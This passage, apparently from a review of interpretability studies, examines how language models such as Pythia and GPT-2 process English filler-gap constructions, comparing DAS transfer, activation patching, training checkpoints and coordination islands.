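| Inversion | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
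| Containing phrase | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.54 | 2.06 |
| Fronting for discourse | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 (n.s.) |

The type of filler matters at the filler itself and at the next word, and then its effect fades. This is roughly what one would expect if the model first processes the particular words of a construction and later relies on a more general record that an object is missing. But the containing phrase is the only feature with a significant effect at the verb, where a match adds 4.12. This large effect does not fit the account, since what stands outside the clause should matter less by then.

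These coefficients are based on only a few distinct patterns. Every construction matches itself on all four features, and so do the two kinds of embedded question when compared with each other. The paper does not mention excluding tests of a direction on its own construction. If the regression included them, part of the apparent effect of similarity is the advantage of testing a direction on the kind of sentence it came from.

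A principal component analysis, which compresses the table of transfer scores into two dimensions, showed a similar pattern. The person and thing versions of a construction generally fell close together, as did clefts and topicalization, while relative clauses usually lay apart. At the filler, the constructions with wh-words formed a cluster. Shared wording may contribute to these groupings too. The feature table lists the filler of a cleft as silent, but in the templates both clefts and topicalization have "the boy" in the filler slot, and their competing continuations begin with the same word.

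### How far frequency explains the pattern

Boguraev and colleagues propose that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions because the training data contains enough examples of them. They suggest that rare constructions have too few examples for this and so depend on the mechanisms of similar common ones. This predicts that common constructions should be sources of transfer and rare ones sinks. Incoming transfer did fall as frequency rose, but outgoing transfer rose only weakly.

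Topicalization and relative clauses went against the trend. Topicalization is as rare as the pseudo-cleft but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most common construction but were a poor source of transfer. Boguraev and colleagues explain both exceptions by dissimilarity. Topicalization is the only construction they code as having a full phrase as its filler, whereas the pseudo-cleft's filler is a wh-word, as in the common constructions. Rozner and Shain also found the weakest transfer to and from topicalization, which supports this part of the explanation.

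The case for relative clauses is less convincing. Boguraev and colleagues note that no other construction combines a wh-word, a containing noun phrase and obligatory fronting. But by their coding, relative clauses share as many features with pseudo-clefts and topicalization as embedded questions do. Among the rare constructions, only clefts share more features with embedded questions than with relative clauses, and the difference is a single feature, the containing verb phrase. Each kind of embedded question can also transfer to the other kind, which is very similar, while relative clauses have no such close match.

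These data include too few constructions to establish the frequency account. The seven constructions have only five distinct counts, since pseudo-clefts and topicalization tie at 6 and the two kinds of embedded question share one total. Two of the seven need a separate explanation, which was proposed after the results were known. The low counts are also uncertain. If such examples occur at random, a count of 6 is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 13. The counts also come from a small web corpus, not the text the Pythia models trained on.

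Pseudo-clefts are rare, but they may be frequent enough to learn. At a rate of 6 in 16,622, a billion sentences would contain about 360,000 of them. Reusing an existing mechanism might still be easier for a model than building a new one, but that is a claim about training, so it can't be tested by measuring transfer in a finished model. The 2026 evidence is mixed. Kumon and Yanaka found that common constructions reach a shared mechanism earlier, while Desai and Nair found better transfer from topicalization to questions than the reverse. Boguraev and colleagues themselves acknowledge that frequency may not be the only factor, since the Transformer design might suit some constructions better.

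### Transfer between one-clause and two-clause sentences

A general mechanism should also work when the gap lies in a deeper clause. Boguraev and colleagues tested this by applying directions learned from sentences such as "I know who the man liked" to sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They applied each direction at the corresponding word in both clauses. For instance, they applied the direction learned at "liked" to both "said" and "liked" in the second sentence. For comparison, they trained directions on two-clause sentences.

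The one-clause directions worked from the filler to the first noun, "nurse". They failed from the first verb, "said", to the second "the", and then recovered gradually, with transfer clearly above chance at the final "liked". They worked at the beginning because a language model reads from left to right, and up to "nurse" nothing distinguishes the longer sentence from a one-clause one. Boguraev and colleagues point out that "said" is a kind of verb that can introduce another clause, and the one-clause training sentences had no verbs of that kind.

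In the one-clause sentences, the verb is also the last word before the prediction, so a direction learned there only has to change that prediction. But after "said", four more words come before the model has to choose between a full stop and a pronoun. A swap at "said" can affect that choice only if the change carries over to later words. The failure at "said" is therefore poor evidence that the two clauses have different filler-gap mechanisms. The weak result at the second "the" is better evidence, since the next two words in both kinds of sentence are the subject and the verb before the gap.

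Boguraev and colleagues write in their introduction that generalization "does not seem to extend across clausal boundaries", and they conclude in their discussion that main and embedded clauses have different mechanisms. In their conclusion they call the transfer weak, which fits the data better because transfer recovers at the final verb. Rozner and Shain found substantial transfer between one-clause and two-clause sentences, at 0.69 on their log-odds scale, compared with 1.12 among one-clause sentences and 1.36 among two-clause ones. They tested only the continuation after the gap, so their result corresponds most closely to the one at the final verb. Together the two studies suggest that the model predicts the gap in partly the same way in both kinds of sentence but carries the filler through the intervening clause differently.

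### A noisy rule or graded categories

The main patterns also appeared in the Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At the verb, the coefficient for matching animacy was 2.18 in the smaller model and 2.45 in the larger, compared with 2.13 in the main model. The coefficient for a matching containing phrase stayed close to 2 in both. Some smaller effects changed; for example, fronting for discourse no longer had a significant effect at "the" in either model. The main results therefore do not depend on one model size, but all three models learned from the same text, so their agreement is not an independent test of the frequency account.

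Boguraev and colleagues offer two explanations for the imperfect transfer. The models may have learned a noisy version of the rule that people follow, or the categories may be graded in people too, since nearly all syntactic theories allow exceptions and human behaviour varies. They accept that they cannot tell from their experiments which explanation is right, partly because researchers disagree about how systematic a network's behaviour must be to count as following a rule. Some of the loss may also come from the method, if a direction trained on one construction captures peculiarities of its sentences as well as the filler.

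Boguraev and colleagues propose testing whether priming in people is stronger between filler-gap constructions that share the features in their regression. A researcher could, for instance, have people read embedded questions and then measure how much more easily they process clefts and relative clauses. If priming followed the same pattern as transfer in the models, that would favour the graded reading. Equal priming across all the constructions would suggest that the unevenness comes from the models or the method.

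The study uses only English sentences in which the gap is a direct object. The sentences come from templates and differ systematically from natural text. Boguraev and colleagues would like to use natural sentences, but matched pairs are hard to find among them.

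## Which model components carry the dependency, and how it is learned and blocked

Boguraev and colleagues swapped their directions in the residual stream, which at a given layer combines the output of every attention head and MLP up to that point. Two constructions could look alike there even if different components processed them. Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching to test the components individually. They swapped one component's activations at a time between the two sentences of a minimal pair and measured the effect with ODDS. Patching involves no training, so it cannot overfit to a particular set of sentences.

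### From the filler to the verb

Kumon and Yanaka built new sentences for the same seven constructions from a vocabulary of 4,275 words, with a wider range of fillers and output words. As a control, they used facts about capital cities, such as "Paris is the capital of France", where the model has to carry information over a similar distance without any filler. Their main model, Pythia 1B, has 16 layers with 8 attention heads each.

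Some high scores are inevitable with this method. Patching the residual stream at "who" in the first layer is almost the same as changing the word, and patching it at "liked" after the last layer copies the other sentence's prediction. The informative scores show where the filler's effect passes from "who" to "liked". In Pythia 1B, scores at the verb rise sharply around layer 7, and heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 stand out (the layer number comes first, then the head number, both counted from zero).

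In Kumon and Yanaka's account, MLPs in the early layers process the filler and encode its role in the sentence. Attention heads in the middle layers then bring this information to the verb, where later MLPs use it to predict the next token, such as a full stop instead of "her". The same few heads mattered in all seven constructions, while the capital-city sentences showed a different pattern.

The larger Pythia models also had a small set of shared heads, as did two sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The Gemma result is useful because the models in the 2025 study all learned from the same text. In Gemma, the scores were higher for relative clauses than for the other constructions.

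However, Kumon and Yanaka patched activations only within a single construction, never from a question into a cleft, and compared the resulting score maps. They found that the same heads carry the filler in questions and clefts, but a head could carry a different signal in each. The transfer experiments of 2025 tested whether the signals are interchangeable, so the two studies make a stronger case together than either does alone.

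Kumon and Yanaka ran the same analysis on negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context. "Any" can follow "if the guest eats" but is odd after "while the guest eats". They tested eight contexts and found no shared mechanism. With the negative determiner "no", information reached the last word in earlier layers, and the most important attention and MLP blocks differed between conditionals and superlatives. They suggest that these words depend on both syntax and meaning, in ways that vary with the context.

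Patching therefore does not find sharing wherever it is applied, which makes the filler-gap result more convincing. But the filler-gap templates all have a filler, an article, a noun and a verb in the same order, while the sentences with "any" vary much more in length and structure. Some of the difference between the maps could come from that.

The three heads also had high scores in 20 natural sentences from the web corpus that Boguraev and colleagues used for their frequency counts. All 20 contained embedded questions, so the evidence for sharing between constructions still comes from templates.

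### Scaling the three heads

If these heads carry the filler, amplifying them should help the model handle other filler-gap sentences better. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activations by factors from 0.8 to 2 and tested Pythia 1B on BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs. The model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence in the pair the higher probability.

Factors above 1 improved accuracy on filler-gap pairs, or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. As the factor increased from 0.8 to 1.5, accuracy rose steadily on all but one of the patterns with room to improve. These patterns included gaps in subject position and gaps far from their fillers, although the patching experiments used only object gaps.

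Accuracy also rose outside the filler-gap category, with noticeable gains on "any", quantifiers and islands. The island gain is surprising because a stronger filler signal might make a forbidden gap more acceptable. Subject-verb agreement improved only where a phrase or relative clause separated the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure more generally. If so, the filler-gap constructions would share these heads with one another and with other constructions. Scaling three arbitrary heads the same way would help show how much of the improvement is specific to these three.

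The practical benefit seems small so far. HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and guessing would score 50%. Scaling the relevant heads by 1.5 raised the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on this test from 52.3% to 54.9%.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) found that subject-verb, determiner-noun and pronoun agreement rely on overlapping sets of individual units in seven models. The filler-gap patterns in BLiMP shared only 13% of their most responsive units with one another, compared with 5% for patterns from other categories. However, these filler-gap patterns could still all share a direction spread over many units.

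### DAS on new words and templates

Boguraev and colleagues chose DAS partly because earlier work had found that its results generalize well, but they drew their training and test sentences from the same templates. Kumon and Yanaka trained leave-one-out directions and tested them on the held-out construction with two sets of sentences. One set used the vocabulary and templates of the training sentences, and the other used new ones. Patching gave consistent results on both sets, but the DAS directions failed to generalize to the set with new vocabulary and templates.

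DAS also differed from patching when the words were familiar. It gave lower scores to the combined output of a layer's attention heads, especially in the early and middle layers, so someone relying on DAS alone would overestimate the relative importance of the later layers. The two methods agreed better when Kumon and Yanaka applied DAS to single heads.

They attribute the failure to overfitting, with the directions capturing peculiarities of the training sentences. The new test set changed the words and the templates together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Too little training data may also have contributed. Kumon and Yanaka trained each direction on 400 examples and reported similar trends with 800. Desai and Nair found 400 too few in their smaller model, where scores levelled off at about 2,000. Boguraev and colleagues also used training sets of 400 sentences, so their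 directions could also be overfitted or undertrained.

The failure weakens the case that the directions learned in 2025 describe a general filler-gap feature. Their exact scores may depend on the words in the templates, and so may more detailed results based on those scores, such as the ranking of source and sink constructions. The central finding, that the seven constructions share a mechanism, is better supported because patching also provides evidence for it and doesn't involve learning a direction that could overfit. Rozner and Shain also found transfer without learning a direction.

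### The order of learning

Kumon and Yanaka patched the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at six checkpoints saved during training, from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. Scores rose faster in the earlier layers than in the later ones. In the residual stream, embedded questions were close to their final scores by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training, while pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. Scores for individual attention heads settled sooner in both constructions.

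The same heads end up handling both constructions, but they handle the more common one first. This fits the frequency account but doesn't settle its claim about borrowing. Pseudo-clefts might rely on a mechanism already learned from questions, or examples of pseudo-clefts might slowly help to shape that mechanism too. Training a model on text without embedded questions would test this more directly.

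Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step. By step 1,000 it has processed about 2 billion, which is too many for studying how a model learns from as much language as a child hears. Desai and Nair examined a much smaller model, with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, trained on the BabyLM corpus. This corpus contains about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child is estimated to hear by age 12, and includes conversations, speech to children, subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles.

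They trained DAS directions on matrix questions and topicalization at 19 checkpoints. MAX ODDS was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens and about 3 after 10 million. Scores above 8, which Desai and Nair count as strong, began to appear after around 50 million. At 100 million tokens the averages were:

| Direction learned on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
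| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Transfer is weaker than the effect within a construction, but even a score of 6.21 multiplies the odds by about 500. Desai and Nair's claim that the dependency does not generalize to other constructions is therefore too strong. They mention punctuation as a possible confound. A direction that only made the end of a sentence more likely could work on both constructions, and they did not report controls like those of 2025.

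Topicalization transferred better to questions than questions did to topicalization. Desai and Nair had expected the reverse, because questions are far more common. The topicalization direction kept 80% of its own score when applied to questions, while the question direction kept only 59% when applied to topicalization. They suggest that frequent exposure may give questions a more specialized representation, while topicalization has to rely on a more general one.

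The result counts against a simple rule that transfer runs from common constructions to rare ones. It conflicts less with the 2025 data than it appears to. Topicalization received little transfer in that study despite being rare, although Desai and Nair describe it as a sink construction there.

It is also unclear whether the asymmetry lasts. Desai and Nair examined nine later checkpoints, up to 1 billion tokens, from repeated training on the same 100-million-word corpus. They write in the main text that transfer in the two directions became similar, but in a graph caption they write that the asymmetry persisted and increased slightly.

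### Slow learning and language-specific biases

Desai and Nair base their case for language-specific biases on how late these effects appeared. Children have robust knowledge of filler-gap dependencies between the ages of 3 and 5. But the effects were weak at the 10-million-token checkpoint, which is meant to correspond to the input of a child aged 2 to 5. Desai and Nair argue that a learner that only predicts the next word needs far more language than a child does.

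The results are good evidence that this model learns slowly, but they do not show what it lacks. The model learned from text alone, while children also hear intonation, see what people are talking about and interact with them. A more efficient network might learn faster without any built-in grammar. Training models with and without a specific grammatical bias on the same text would better test whether that bias is what the model lacks.

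The checkpoint at 10 million tokens may also understate how much a model can learn from that much language. The model was still on its first pass through the corpus at that point, and its scores kept rising during later passes, beginning to level off only at around 500 to 700 million tokens. Several passes over the first 10 million tokens might therefore have produced a stronger effect. The comparison with children also depends partly on the threshold chosen for a strong effect, because no known ODDS value corresponds to a young child's knowledge.

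### Blocking in coordinated verb phrases

Knowing the dependency includes knowing where a gap is not allowed. In 1967 the linguist John Ross proposed that a filler cannot come from only one half of a coordination. This explains why "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. Yet "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine, even though its gap is also only in the second half. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) uses such cases to study how models block the dependency to varying degrees.

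The researchers turned 33 coordinated verb phrases into templates for embedded questions and computed the wh-licensing score for each in 25 models, with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. About 20 people had rated each phrase on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores correlated with the human ratings in every model, with coefficients between 0.54 and 0.80. For example, "looked down and saw" had an average rating of 6.29 and a wh-licensing score of 6.75 in GPT-2, while "baked cookies and won" had an average rating of 2.16 and a score of 0.83.

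To find out whether ordinary questions use the same mechanism, Boguraev and Mahowald trained DAS directions on sentences such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to sentences such as "I saw what she went back and got". They used three small models, GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B. For each direction, they also trained a control on the same pairs with the labels flipped and subtracted its score. This helps remove effects that DAS can produce just because the two sentences in a pair are easy to tell apart.

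The ordinary question direction had a larger effect where the model linked the filler more strongly to the gap. Because the models broadly agree with people, the direction generally transferred better to sentences that people find more acceptable. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that coordinated sentences use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism, and that unacceptable ones block it to varying degrees.

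Part of this correlation follows from the definitions of the two scores. If a swap replaced the model's whole state with that of the source sentence, ODDS would equal the wh-licensing score, apart from the base of the logarithm. When the wh-licensing score is low, the model makes similar predictions with and without the filler, so a swap has little difference to transfer. The better evidence for a shared mechanism is that the question direction works at all on acceptable coordinated sentences. A weak effect in unacceptable ones could mean either that something blocked the mechanism or that it never became active.

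Boguraev and Mahowald then looked for how the dependency is blocked. Using eight acceptable and eight unacceptable verb phrases, they trained directions to make the model treat unacceptable sentences like acceptable ones. The positions of all 33 verb phrases along these directions correlated with the models' wh-licensing scores. In GPT-2, swapping values along these directions had strong effects well before the second verb, which has the gap.

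To see what the direction encodes, Boguraev and Mahowald ran 100,000 short fragments of books through GPT-2 and measured where each fell along it at the word "and" in one layer. Fragments such as "crept up and stolen" fell at the acceptable end, and fragments such as "meat and bread" fell at the unacceptable end. They propose that the model represents two uses of "and" differently. In acceptable sentences it expresses a relation between events, such as sequence or purpose, while in unacceptable ones it simply joins two things. This resembles the linguist Andrew Kehler's account, in which a filler can leave a coordination if one event naturally follows or results from the other.

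They stress that this analysis is qualitative and noisy, and that they cannot rule out simpler differences such as whether the first verb has an object. That alternative is hard to dismiss because all eight acceptable training phrases begin with a verb without a direct object, as in "looked down" or "went home", and all eight unacceptable ones begin with a verb that has one, as in "baked cookies" or "ate candy". After "baked cookies and", the next word could easily be another noun, whereas a verb should follow "looked down and". The direction may reflect only this expectation, which would also explain why "meat and bread" falls at the unacceptable end. Repeating the experiment with first verbs that all have objects would help distinguish the two explanations.
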